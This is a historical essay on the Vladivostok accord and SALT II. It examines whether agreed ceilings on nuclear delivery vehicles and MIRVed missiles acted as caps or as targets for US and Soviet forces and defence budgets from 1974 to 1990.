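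Kissinger's staff noticed some of the problem. The memorandum covering their December fact sheet, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, describes an earlier plan to distribute transcripts of the Ford, Schlesinger and Kissinger press conferences with it. Its writer had second thoughts because the Ford and Schlesinger transcripts contained inaccuracies that might mislead.

### From parity to the budget

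Ford's two statements depend on a chain of reasoning, and the documents support some parts of it better than others.

The limit began to turn into a goal when Ford adopted the Vladivostok numbers as the definition of parity. The Jackson amendment of 1972 had called for equality without settling how to measure it, and Vladivostok supplied two numbers. When a reporter asked on 2 December how the two sides would compare in warheads, Ford answered that they were equal on delivery systems and equal on MIRVs. At the time, the Soviet Union had more delivery vehicles and the United States had nearly all the MIRVed missiles. Only the limits were equal, but Ford spoke as if the existing forces were too.

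Once the permitted number defines parity, a smaller force looks inferior whatever its military value. Kissinger's phrase for this was "perceived inferiority". Colby made the same point in a briefing to the National Security Council on 29 January 1975. He said that a Soviet lead in launchers and delivery vehicles would not have changed the basic situation of mutual deterrence, but it could have given Moscow "a politically useful image of superiority" among people who looked mainly at quantity. The accord removed that worry by stopping the Soviet Union from going above 2,400. Colby's reasoning implies that an American force of 2,000 would bring the worry back, though he did not say so. In the same briefing he showed that the American programme would give the United States more warheads than the Soviet Union throughout the next ten years, so the inferiority would have been only in the number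 the treaty counted.

The administration's handling of throw weight, or missile payload, suggests that it mattered which categories the accord limited. The Soviet advantage in payload was far larger than any likely gap in launchers, and it worried the Pentagon more. But the accord set no limit on payload, and nobody in the administration spoke of an obligation to match it. Kissinger said on 7 December that the United States would not match throw weight "simply for the abstract purpose of being equal in every category". Practical differences may also explain this, since matching Soviet payload would have required large new missiles, while the United States could keep up in launchers by postponing retirements. Still, it's hard to see why the administration treated equality as an obligation only for launchers unless the agreed limits made the difference.

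The next step, using the shortfall to justify spending, is the best documented. Kissinger recommended it privately, and Ford took it publicly the same day. General Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, followed within a week. The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974) reported him telling an association of military communications specialists that mutual reductions were the ultimate goal, but that in the meantime the country had to ensure the adequacy of its arsenal "within the bounds of mutual agreed constraints". The reporter took this to mean that he favoured building up to the limits. Brown had not said so explicitly, and "adequacy" could have meant replacing weapons as easily as adding them.

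A force can also be worth keeping for the next negotiation. Kissinger wanted the larger budget partly so that Moscow would finish the treaty, and he thought that only a build-up could win lower limits later. Schlesinger suggested that Ford tell the public he wanted reductions but would "not reduce unilaterally" as long as he was President. If reductions are measured from the permitted level, retiring old bombers without replacing them starts to look like a unilateral reduction. Nobody in the Council drew that conclusion on 2 December, but it was not far-fetched, since the United States had kept about 250 unwanted delivery vehicles through the autumn because of the talks.

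Sloss noticed that this reasoning would weigh more heavily on the United States, which would have to build up to reach 2,400 while the Soviet Union could cut back to it. The Americans might therefore have to spend more to maintain parity and would meet more political opposition in doing so. He thought the Soviet Union had also gained, because the agreement gave it parity in MIRVed missiles years before it could deploy them, and that its leaders might even slow their programme as a result.

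All of this explains why officials would argue for more money. It does not establish whether Congress or the President then paid for forces they would otherwise have given up, which can be tested only against the budgets.

### Jackson and the Wall Street Journal

Jackson, whose amendment had demanded equal limits, attacked the agreement for setting them too high. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*, he wanted Congress to send it back for renegotiation, and Kissinger's 7 December news conference was the climax of the administration's counter-offensive. Jackson had circulated a memorandum the day before the news conference. A reporter there understood it to argue that the agreement could lead the United States to spend billions more than originally planned. As his own example, the reporter said the 24 missiles on a single Trident submarine could involve more than a billion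 dollars.

Schlesinger thought that Jackson had trapped himself. He told the Council that the senator had always argued for equal totals, "and you got that". But Jackson had wanted reductions as well as equality, so his objection to 2,400 was consistent with what he had asked for. Earlier that year, in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, President Nixon (1974) had replied to the senator's advice on the talks that he, like Jackson, hoped for equivalence at reduced levels of forces. The Soviet Union had the larger force and refused to reduce it, so the quickest way to equality was to let the smaller force grow.

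Kissinger replied that if Congress wanted the agreement renegotiated, it should also vote $5 billion to $10 billion for strategic forces, because only an American build-up would give Moscow a reason to accept lower numbers. He added, with some sarcasm, that after such a build-up a limit of 2,400 might count as a reduction for both sides, "and so some theoretical satisfaction might be achieved politically".

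Kissinger repeated the cost argument he had made to the Council, but on MIRVed missiles he undercut it. On 2 December he had told the Council that only a large American programme could have brought a lower MIRV limit. Five days later he told reporters that the limit came substantially from American proposals, which the administration had fitted to the minimum programme it thought American security required. He added that "no major attempt was made to see whether a hundred less would have worked". By his account, the United States had not tried very hard to get a limit of 1,220, though it may not have been able to get one.

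As Ford's advisers discussed it, the Wall Street Journal editorial charged that the accord left the United States inferior. Ford singled out its claim about 500 Soviet medium bombers and Cuba. His advisers thought the claim referred to the Badger, which Schlesinger regarded as an offset to American forward-based systems, and Ford said the Soviet Union had no armaments in Cuba for such planes. Schlesinger called most of the editorial nonsense and blamed Jackson's circle for feeding the criticism, but he also thought the criticism was useful, because Ford might have a bigger problem if the whole attack came from the left.

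Throw weight was the more serious complaint. Ford answered on 2 December that the United States was free to increase its own payload if the military recommended it and Congress provided the money. Kissinger added that existing American silos could hold missiles with many times the payload of the current ones, and that the agreement allowed each side to enlarge its silos by 15 per cent. He doubted that matching Soviet throw weight would help, because bigger missiles would not make American silos any safer. He thought better accuracy would probably leave land-based missiles on both sides vulnerable within ten years anyway, and he preferred moving more of the force to sea.

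Ford had called the freedom to add payload and warheads one of the benefits of the agreement. When a reporter asked whether he would call that an arms race, he said it would be an attempt at equality. This was an effective answer to Jackson's camp, since it showed that the accord did not lock in a Soviet lead, but it also conceded the arms controllers' main complaint.

### The arms controllers

Critics who favoured disarmament objected that the limits did not restrain the important competition. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law-review article, Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could replace 1,320 of its 1,410 silo-based missiles with larger MIRVed ones. This would raise its land-based warheads from 1,410 to at least 6,700, enough to threaten the American silos. The United States could respond by building larger missiles, which Firmage and Henry expected to bring another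 huge jump in the arms race and the arms budget, or the two countries could phase out land-based missiles. They preferred the phase-out, but they also wanted full development of the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which they regarded as more stable than missiles in silos.

Kissinger conceded that it was extremely difficult to limit quality, because it is hard to control something nobody can describe. He argued that fixed numbers made improvements in quality less dangerous. People feared the combination of better missiles and more missiles, he said, and if neither side could add launchers, neither could plausibly gain superiority. A reporter cited a projection of about 11,000 American and 8,000 or 9,000 Soviet warheads by 1985. Kissinger replied that without the agreement the Soviet figure would certainly have been above 11,000 and might have reached 20,000.

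Sloss doubted that the fixed numbers would do much to reassure military planners. The worst cases foreseen for the next decade involved accuracy, anti-submarine warfare and the number of warheads on each missile, and the agreement limited none of them. He was equally sceptical of the alarm that the limits were too high, and judged that limits as much as 25 per cent lower would have made little strategic difference. His main worry was political. Because the ceiling was well above the current American force, excluding obsolete weapons, some critics believed it "virtually assures" pressure for major new programmes just to reach it.

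The trade press agreed with the arms controllers on the facts but drew different conclusions. Aviation Week (1974) wrote on 9 December that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated" to modernise their forces. The same issue reported that the United States would press ahead with the MX missile and the State Department had begun a campaign to win acceptance for the accord.

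Paul Doty of Harvard gave the most balanced criticism. In *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (Doty, 1975), he judged that the limits were high enough to allow most of the weapons that the two sides planned, and would "begin to be felt" only after both sides had reached them. He credited the negotiators with settling old quarrels, including those over forward-based systems and the British and French submarines, and so leaving a framework in which real limits might follow.

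Intelligence estimates mostly support his view. Colby's January briefing compared the Soviet forces expected with and without the accord. The forecasts for MIRVed missiles differed little until 1979, after which the accord was expected to hold the Soviet force about 500 launchers below the earlier projection. The total ceiling of 2,400 was an exception to Doty's rule, because Colby expected the Soviet Union to stay within it by dismantling silos at two missile complexes, retiring its Bison bombers and deploying fewer mobile missiles than it otherwise would have.

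Arms controllers also wanted reductions, and the administration answered that the two sides first had to agree on a base. Kissinger told the Council that while forces were rising there was no common level to cut from. In public he used his claim that the exact number made no difference to argue for later cuts. If the gap between 2,400 and 2,000 hardly mattered for security, he argued, neither side would have much reason to refuse the lower figure once their forces had stopped growing. A later administration paper on the SALT debate, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, similarly argues that the equality in the Vladivostok framework set a precedent for tighter limits.

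The argument is sensible, because two sides can hardly agree on equal cuts while one is catching up with the other. But it assumes that forces will stay the same size while the talks continue. If each government treats the agreed base as a minimum, forces will rise to it in the meantime, and reductions will start from a higher level than existed when the two sides made the agreement. On 2 December Kissinger put support for the defence budget first, and he did not want the Soviet Union to think that Washington was too anxious for changes before the treaty was signed. Ford spoke of moving to further reductions at some point between 1975 and 1980.

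Sloss identified three groups of critics. The first wanted arms control and found the agreement too weak. The second distrusted such agreements and expected the high limits to encourage competition. The third doubted that the agreement would affect the competition either way and objected to the exaggerated claims for it. Most critics agreed that talks on reductions should not wait until the 1980s. According to press reports that Sloss cited, the two governments revised their written understanding so that those talks could begin earlier, and he thought the critics' pressure was the likely reason. He doubted that the three groups would unite to defeat the accord, since the supporters of arms control would probably settle for what they could get.

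### The budgets for fiscal 1976 and 1977

In December 1974 Schlesinger's figure for the whole defence budget was $94.6 billion, only $1.6 billion, or less than 2 per cent, above the budget office's. He thought the office had already raised its figure to $94 billion. Strategic forces took less than a fifth of the defence budget. Ford told reporters that strategic spending would stay about level apart from inflation, even as the Trident and the B-1 entered the force. This suggests he did not plan to use the ceiling to justify a surge in nuclear forces.

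Level spending could still be an effect of the ceiling. Congress had already cut Ford's current defence budget by $2.6 billion, and he told the Council that the next Congress would give him even more trouble. An argument about parity could have helped him prevent further cuts without producing a visible rise in the budget. The figures alone do not show whether this happened or whether Congress would have paid for the same forces anyway.

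For fiscal 1977, Donald Rumsfeld, who had succeeded Schlesinger, requested $112.7 billion in total obligational authority, which is permission to commit money in that year and later ones, and estimated outlays at $100.1 billion. Both figures are in the opening statement to the House Armed Services Committee that he sent to Ford in *Memorandum for the President* (Rumsfeld, 1976). The estimated outlays were about 6 per cent above what Schlesinger had wanted for the year before, and inflation could account for much of that rise. Like the earlier figures, these cover every kind of force, so they do not show that the Vladivostok ceiling affected spending.

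Individual weapons are a better place to look for the limits' effect on the budget. In April 1976 the Air Force presented House appropriators with an amendment to the 1977 budget for Minuteman missiles, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1977* (1976). The missiles fitted within both Vladivostok limits, but the Air Force had reasons to want them with or without a treaty.

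In the clearest case from these years, however, the administration cited the limit as a reason to wait. The House added a Trident submarine that the administration had not requested, and the administration objected, in a paper at the Ford Library, that this was premature. It argued that the rate of building depended on how long the Poseidon missiles could stay in service and how many launchers a SALT agreement would permit. Each new Trident would add 24 missiles to a MIRVed force that the Pentagon already planned to take above 1,320, so extra submarines might only force the retirement of Poseidons that still worked.

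## What SALT II allowed, 1977–1979

Ford left office in January 1977 without a treaty. His negotiators had settled much of the text in Geneva but could not agree with the Soviets on two weapons. One was the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that Moscow called medium-range and Washington suspected could reach the United States. The other was the American cruise missile, a pilotless jet that carries a warhead. Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, decided to reopen the Vladivostok ceilings as well.

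### The deep cuts of March 1977

On 21 March Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, described the plan to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin's *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977) records Vance as saying that the two sides should begin real reductions "instead of merely adapting" to the levels they had or planned. Arms controllers had made the same complaint about Vladivostok since 1974.

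Vance handed over the full text in Moscow a week later. According to the Soviet transcript in the University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), it limited each side to between 1,800 and 2,000 delivery vehicles, including 1,100 to 1,200 MIRVed missiles. No more than 550 of the MIRVed missiles could be ICBMs. Each side could keep 150 modern heavy missiles, about half the number of Soviet launchers for them. Neither side could modify its existing ICBMs, develop new ones or deploy mobile ones, so the United States would have cancelled the MX. Vance's fallback was to sign the Vladivostok numbers and postpone negotiating limits on the Backfire and cruise missiles.

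Vance told Dobrynin that the United States had 2,150 delivery vehicles, so it would have had to give up between 150 and 350. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 and would have had to give up 500 to 700. The limit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs equaled the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States had deployed. The Soviet Union was still converting its silos and had passed 550 by November 1978.

Dobrynin asked what his country would get in exchange. Vance conceded that the cut in the total would hurt the Soviet side more, but said the cut in MIRVed missiles would hurt the United States more because it was further ahead. That was true only relative to American plans, because the United States had about 1,050 MIRVed missiles and could still have added about 150 under a limit of 1,200. Vance also offered to cancel the MX as compensation for the cut in heavy missiles. The offer had some value to Moscow because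 an accurate new ICBM would have threatened Soviet silos, but the Soviet Union would have been scrapping existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of one that had not been built.

On 30 March Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Vance that the proposals violated the Vladivostok understanding and could not be a basis for talks. Brezhnev repeated the refusal that evening. In his memoir, which the State Department's *January–May 1977* quotes, Vance wrote that he had expected objections to particular numbers and perhaps a counteroffer. Instead Brezhnev called the American position "unconstructive and one-sided" and made no counterproposal.

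Gromyko had given some of the reasons two days earlier. He asked what stability there could be if each new American government threw out what the last one had agreed. He also warned that new American proposals entitled Moscow to reopen its own old claims, above all the one about American aircraft based within reach of Soviet territory. Brezhnev had dropped that claim at Vladivostok in the bargain that set the ceiling at 2,400. The ceiling was hard to lower on its own because each side had made concessions on other subjects to reach it. Vance replied that if Moscow raised the issue of those aircraft, Washington would raise that of the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe.

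Moscow also rejected the fallback, which kept the ceilings of 2,400 and 1,320, so attachment to 2,400 does not fully explain the refusal. Gromyko objected that leaving out cruise missiles would move the arms race "into a new channel" and insisted that the Vladivostok understanding already covered them. Vance had read the text and thought it referred only to ballistic missiles carried by aircraft.

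In his memoir, Dobrynin wrote that Carter gave up an achievable treaty to pursue drastic reductions. He has a point about the delay, which lasted more than two years. But the March proposal did influence the final text, as the later bargaining shows.

### Back to the Vladivostok numbers

Over the following months the two governments agreed on a three-part outline. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it consisted of a treaty based on Vladivostok that would run through 1985, a protocol of about three years that would temporarily limit the disputed weapons, and a statement of principles to guide a third round of talks. The outline kept the framework the Soviet Union wanted but included some of the tighter limits the United States wanted.

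Gromyko brought new offers to Carter in Washington in September 1977. The State Department memorandum of their meeting shows them bargaining step by step from the Vladivostok figures. The limit of 1,320 remained, but it now covered heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as MIRVed missiles. They agreed on a sublimit of 820 for MIRVed ICBMs. Carter wanted a limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missiles of all kinds, and Gromyko wanted 1,250.

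Gromyko also offered to lower the total from 2,400 to 2,250 after 1980. He called this "somewhat painful" because the two sides had already agreed on the higher figure, and said 2,250 was closer to the American proposal than to 2,400. If so, the Americans were by then proposing more than 2,100, up from a maximum of 2,000 in March, six months earlier.

Carter said he was holding out for 1,200 because the difference between 1,200 and 1,320 would leave room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, which he wanted as a counterweight to the Soviet heavy missiles. He said he would have preferred 1,100, but Congress and the public had to be able to see a general balance. As at Vladivostok, an American weapons programme had helped to set the limit.

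Equality mattered for the ICBM sublimit too. In *Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter*, Walter Mondale had warned against a formula that put bombers with cruise missiles and MIRVed ICBMs under a single cap. The cap would have been the same for both sides, but the United States would have had fewer than 550 MIRVed ICBMs and the Soviet Union 700 to 800. He thought the formula lacked "the perception of equality". A sublimit of 820 for each side avoided this problem by allowing the United States 270 more than it had.

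| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | American proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | none | none | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | none | 550 | 820 |
| Heavy ICBMs | no new launchers | 150 | no new launchers |

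The final total was much closer to Vladivostok than to Carter's proposal. But the limit on MIRVed missiles was at the upper end of his proposed range, and the sublimit on MIRVed ICBMs had no counterpart in the 1974 accord. Carter gave up the most on large land-based missiles. The sublimit was 270 higher than he had proposed, and the Soviet Union kept all 308 of its heavy launchers.

### The treaty of 18 June 1979

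Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna. It set nested limits, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles when the treaty came into force and 2,250 from 1 January 1981, and had until the end of that year to finish dismantling the excess. Up to 1,320 of these could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with cruise missiles of more than 600 kilometres' range. Of those, up to 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, including up to 820 ICBMs.

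Neither side could dig new silos, so any further MIRVed ICBM in a silo had to replace an older missile. Each could test and deploy one new type of "light" ICBM, meaning one with no more weight or payload than the heaviest light missile in service at the signing. In March 1977 Carter had wanted to ban all new types. By September he was suggesting that each side name exceptions from among the missiles it was already working on. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later bargaining records an American proposal to ban new types through 1985 with one exemption for each side, and the treaty took much the same form.

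Unlike the Vladivostok accord, the treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile. A type already in testing could carry no more warheads than it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. The agreed statements in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) list maximums of ten warheads for the heavy Soviet SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The one new light type could have up to ten, and submarine missiles up to fourteen. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three, and promised to stay at three.

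Without these caps, the Soviet Union could have used its lead in payload to put more and smaller warheads on each missile, which the treaty would still have counted only once. The agreed statements partly prevented this by forbidding lighter warheads on existing ICBMs with multiple warheads.

None of SALT II's limits covered the Soviet Backfire bomber. In the statements collected by FAS (1979), Brezhnev confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. At that rate, it could have added about 195 by the end of 1985 without using any of its treaty allowance. It also promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental range.

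### Headroom on the day of signature

The headroom calculated for Vladivostok depends on which American estimate is used. In 1979, however, the two governments declared their own forces in the categories the treaty limited. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 573 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 1,398, 950 and 156. The table compares these forces with the limits.

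| Limit | US force | US headroom | Soviet force | Soviet headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| 2,250 delivery vehicles from 1981 | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |
| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | 1,049 | 271 | 752 | 568 |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 154 | 752 | 448 |
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 270 | 608 | 212 |

The Soviet Union had 608 MIRVed ICBMs and could add 212 under the treaty. It also had 144 MIRVed submarine missiles, which brought its total to 752 MIRVed missiles. It could add 448 to that total, an increase of about 60 per cent. If 212 of those were ICBMs, the other 236 could be submarine missiles.

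The United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 496 MIRVed submarine missiles. The ICBM limit left room for 270 more ICBMs, but under the limit of 1,200 on all MIRVed missiles it could add only 154 unless it retired some of its Poseidon submarine missiles. It already had three bombers equipped for cruise missiles and could convert another 117. Those 154 missiles and 117 bombers would fill the 271 places left under the combined limit of 1,320.

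The treaty required both sides to reduce their delivery vehicles while allowing both to add MIRVed missiles. The Soviet cut of 254 was real, though Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* predicted that Moscow would meet part of it by scrapping ageing bombers and rockets.

The American cut of 33 is less solid. Time put the American force at about 2,150 and concluded that the Pentagon would be able to add weapons. Sloss had counted 2,147 for 1975. His numbers for ICBM and submarine launchers match the 1979 declaration, so the whole difference of 136 is in the bombers, of which he counted 437 and the declaration listed 573. The treaty counted aircraft in reserve, storage or mothballs, which probably explains most of the gap. If so, the United States could have met the 2,250 limit by cutting up stored bombers and then added about 100 delivery vehicles to the force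 it actually used.

Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* gave a third American figure, about 2,240, and reported that arms controllers were dismayed that the treaty would change so little in either arsenal. Supporters could answer that the treaty allowed 250 fewer MIRVed missiles than the Pentagon had planned in December 1974.

The declarations also give a rough idea of how fast the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVed missiles. Between 1 November 1978 and 18 June 1979 it went from 576 MIRVed ICBMs to 608, and from 128 MIRVed submarine missiles to 144. At that rate it would have reached the limits of 820 MIRVed ICBMs in the second half of 1983 and 1,200 MIRVed missiles in the spring of 1985, a few months before the treaty was due to expire. Seven and a half months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Moscow could have sped up. But on this evidence the MIRV limits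 would have done little to slow the Soviet programme until near the end of the treaty's term.

### What the launchers could carry

The Soviet Union had room for 212 more MIRVed ICBMs. If it had used that room for SS-19s with six warheads each, it would have gained 1,272 warheads. Missiles with ten warheads each would have added 2,120, more than the 1,650 on all U.S. Minuteman IIIs.

The higher figure was harder to reach. The treaty allowed ten warheads only on the SS-18 and the one new type, and the Soviet Union could not add to its 308 heavy launchers. To reach 2,120, it would have needed to convert more of its heavy silos, deploy a new light missile with ten warheads, or do both. The gain would also be slightly smaller in either case, because each new missile would replace an older one that had at least one warhead.

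Opponents of the treaty preferred to count every warhead it allowed. *browns deceit on warhead limits*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, compared 6,152 Soviet warheads on MIRVed ICBMs with 1,650 American ones. The Soviet figure is the total for 308 missiles with ten warheads each and 512 with six, which together fill the sublimit of 820. Carter's proposal of March 1977 would have allowed 150 heavy missiles and 400 others, or 3,900 warheads at the same loadings. Moscow rejected it, and the treaty allowed up to about 2,250 more Soviet land-based warheads than the proposal would have.

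The comparison leaves out the weapons where the United States had the advantage. The treaty counted a bomber with cruise missiles as one unit, and a B-52 could carry up to 20 of the missiles. The 117 bombers the United States could still convert might have carried 2,340 cruise missiles, more than the number of warheads the Soviet Union could have gained from 212 ICBMs at ten warheads each. Gromyko had anticipated this in March 1977, when he wanted each B-1 to count as three missiles. Cruise missiles take hours to arrive, so they are much less suited to a surprise attack on silos. Still, the largest unused American warhead allowance was in aircraft, which Carter had asked for.

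### The price of ratification

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. It met "considerable resistance" there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. To get the votes, Carter had to win over some senators who thought American forces were falling behind.

He had already made one large concession to them. In early June, less than two weeks before the signing, he approved full-scale development of the MX, the missile that Vance had offered to cancel in 1977. It would carry ten warheads and be about as large as the treaty allowed a light ICBM to be. In September Carter announced that the Air Force would deploy 200 of them and move them among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners could not know which to attack. The treaty's protocol banned deploying mobile ICBMs, but only until the end of 1981, well before the MX could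 be ready.

Senators then asked for more defence spending. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat influential on military matters, wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Kissinger, now out of office, told the Senate that his support for the treaty depended on a larger defence programme. Carter had been planning growth of about 3 per cent, the goal NATO governments had set in 1977, but on 12 December he announced a five-year plan that averaged more than 4.5 per cent.

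Carter proposed this increase mostly to win Senate votes for the treaty, and the limits themselves had little to do with it. Nunn asked for a percentage increase in the whole defence budget, most of which went to conventional forces, and reaching a permitted number of launchers would have taken far less money. Nor could anyone revive Ford's 1974 argument about keeping up to the ceiling, since the United States was already above 2,250 by the treaty's own count. Senators who wanted a larger budget would have wanted one without a treaty, but Carter's need for two-thirds of the Senate gave them a way to get it. Other events also increased support for a larger budget, including the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran that November, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase Carter would have proposed anyway.

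The limits mattered somewhat more for the MX. The programme was already in the Pentagon's plans in 1974, so the limits did not create it. The missile was also a poor way to fill an allowance, because adding 200 MXs to the existing 1,046 MIRVed missiles would have exceeded the limit of 1,200 by 46, and the United States would have had to retire other missiles. The main military argument for the MX was still the threat that Soviet MIRVed ICBMs posed to the Minuteman silos, and the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to add more of those missiles. A sublimit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs would have weakened that argument, and Carter had been willing to give up the MX to get one.

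The treaty may also have affected the design. Once each side could have only one new ICBM, it had a reason to make that missile as capable as the rules permitted, and the weight limit for a light missile gave designers a maximum to aim for. But the Air Force had wanted a large missile before the rule existed, so its choice of size is weak evidence that the limit was a target. The coming vote better explains the timing of Carter's approval, since he could hardly ask senators to accept 308 Soviet heavy missiles without showing them an American answer.

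The Senate never voted on the treaty. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader to put off the debate. Later that year he announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did. Both the MX and the larger defence plan went ahead without ratification.

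## What each side built under SALT II, 1979–1986

After Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its debate, the treaty's limits depended on his promise that year to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and on a matching promise from Brezhnev. International law still required each government to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it would not join, according to FAS, but that duty did not limit missile numbers.

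Ronald Reagan, who became President in 1981, had once called SALT II "fatally flawed" (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but he continued the arrangement. In May 1982, shortly before the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened, he promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. Moscow agreed to do the same.

By 1984 Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking its promise. His main complaint under the treaty was the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. Washington counted it as a second new type of Soviet ICBM, and the treaty allowed only one. The SS-25 could have counted as an improved SS-13 only if its payload was no more than 5 per cent larger, but the American compliance report described by Gertz (1986) put the increase at 50 per cent. The United States was heading for the same problem. *Forgoing SALT*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Dombey 1986),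 pointed out that the small ICBM the Pentagon was about to put into full-scale development would be a second new American type, after the MX.

Reagan still kept to the numerical limits through 1985, when the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it, and for most of 1986. He announced on 27 May 1986 that the policy would end. In his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1986), he said that future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure".

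### Soviet land-based missiles and the limit of 820

The Soviet force of MIRVed ICBMs is the easiest to follow because some of the Soviet records are now open. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) tabulates Soviet ICBMs by type and year, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The totals below add up the MIRVed types, which are the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, plus the SS-24 from 1987. For 1979 to 1983, the number of improved SS-17s is inferred from the size of the whole force.

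| Year | Soviet MIRVed ICBMs | Room under 820 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 608 | 212 |
| 1980–81 | 758 | 62 |
| 1982–83 | 788 | 32 |
| 1984–86 | 818 | 2 |
| 1987 | 811 | 9 |
| 1988 | 810 | 10 |
| 1989 | 788 | 32 |
| 1990 | 744 | 76 |

About 30 of the SS-18s carried a single large warhead, but they counted as MIRVed because the treaty treated every missile of a type tested with MIRVs that way.

Two other sources support these totals. The Soviet Union declared the same 1979 figure when it signed the treaty. *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s for early 1986, which also makes 818. Its count is based mostly on American defence publications and interviews with officials, so it is independent of Kataev's papers.

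Counting rebuilt silos overstates the number of MIRVed missiles the Soviet Union had deployed in 1979. Podvig's list of silos by hardness (the blast pressure they could survive) counts 818 silos as rebuilt that year, but only 608 of them held MIRVed missiles. Workers were still rebuilding 150, and the other 60 held a version of the older SS-11 whose three warheads could not strike separate targets. The Soviet Union filled the 150 with SS-18s and SS-19s within about a year and replaced the 60 SS-11s by 1984. So in the year it signed the treaty, it had apparently rebuilt, or begun to rebuild, every silo that its MIRVed missiles would occupy in 1984.

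The final number of Soviet MIRVed missiles looks like an old decision, but the dates leave some doubt. The two governments had agreed on the limit of 820 in September 1977, and rebuilding a silo took about a year, so crews could have started the last 150 after Moscow knew the limit. In October 1974 the CIA's Carl Duckett could confirm only 610 silos meant for MIRVed missiles. The Soviet force reached almost exactly that size in 1979 and then grew by 210. If the ceiling led Moscow to build more missiles, they would be among those 210.

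### When Moscow decided

According to Podvig, the Soviet Union made the main decisions before Vladivostok, in an internal dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". Its existing missiles sat in weak silos and were of little use unless it fired first. The leadership had to choose between keeping that force and building one that could survive an attack and retaliate. It chose MIRVed missiles in hardened silos. Development of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 began in 1969 and 1970. The leadership approved all three largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus and hold down the cost of converting silos.

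Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no further growth for the rest of the decade. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type in the missile table by that type's usual number of warheads, and counting each three-warhead SS-11 as three, gives about 6,450 warheads in 1984 and about the same in 1990. The Soviet Union therefore met its plan and kept to it, both while the SALT limits applied and after the United States abandoned them.

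The plan also helps to explain the extra 210 missiles. In 1979, with 608 MIRVed ICBMs, the whole land-based force carried about 5,000 warheads, well short of 6,200. If the plan is as old as Podvig believes, Moscow intended to add those missiles or something equivalent before anyone proposed a limit of 820. The evidence for the plan's age is weaker than the evidence for its size. The versions Podvig describes in detail are from 1977 and 1980, after Vladivostok, and his other source is a 2002 interview with a former official of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission.

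If a country builds up to a limit and stops, the limit could equally have been a target or a binding cap. The Soviet case suggests another possibility, that Moscow accepted a limit its programme already fitted. In March 1977 it rejected a limit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs, which would have cut the programme, and six months later it accepted 820. The American MIRV allowance at Vladivostok had fitted the Pentagon's programme in much the same way.

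After the United States stopped observing the limits in 1986, the number of Soviet MIRVed ICBMs fell to 744 by 1990, as the Soviet Union retired more SS-17s and SS-19s than it deployed SS-24s. This is further evidence that the cap of 820 had not been holding the Soviet Union back, since one would otherwise expect the number to rise. The evidence is imperfect, because Moscow was short of money and may have respected the old limit to help the START negotiations, but it agrees with Podvig's view that internal factors, above all the cost of converting silos, set the scale of the programme.

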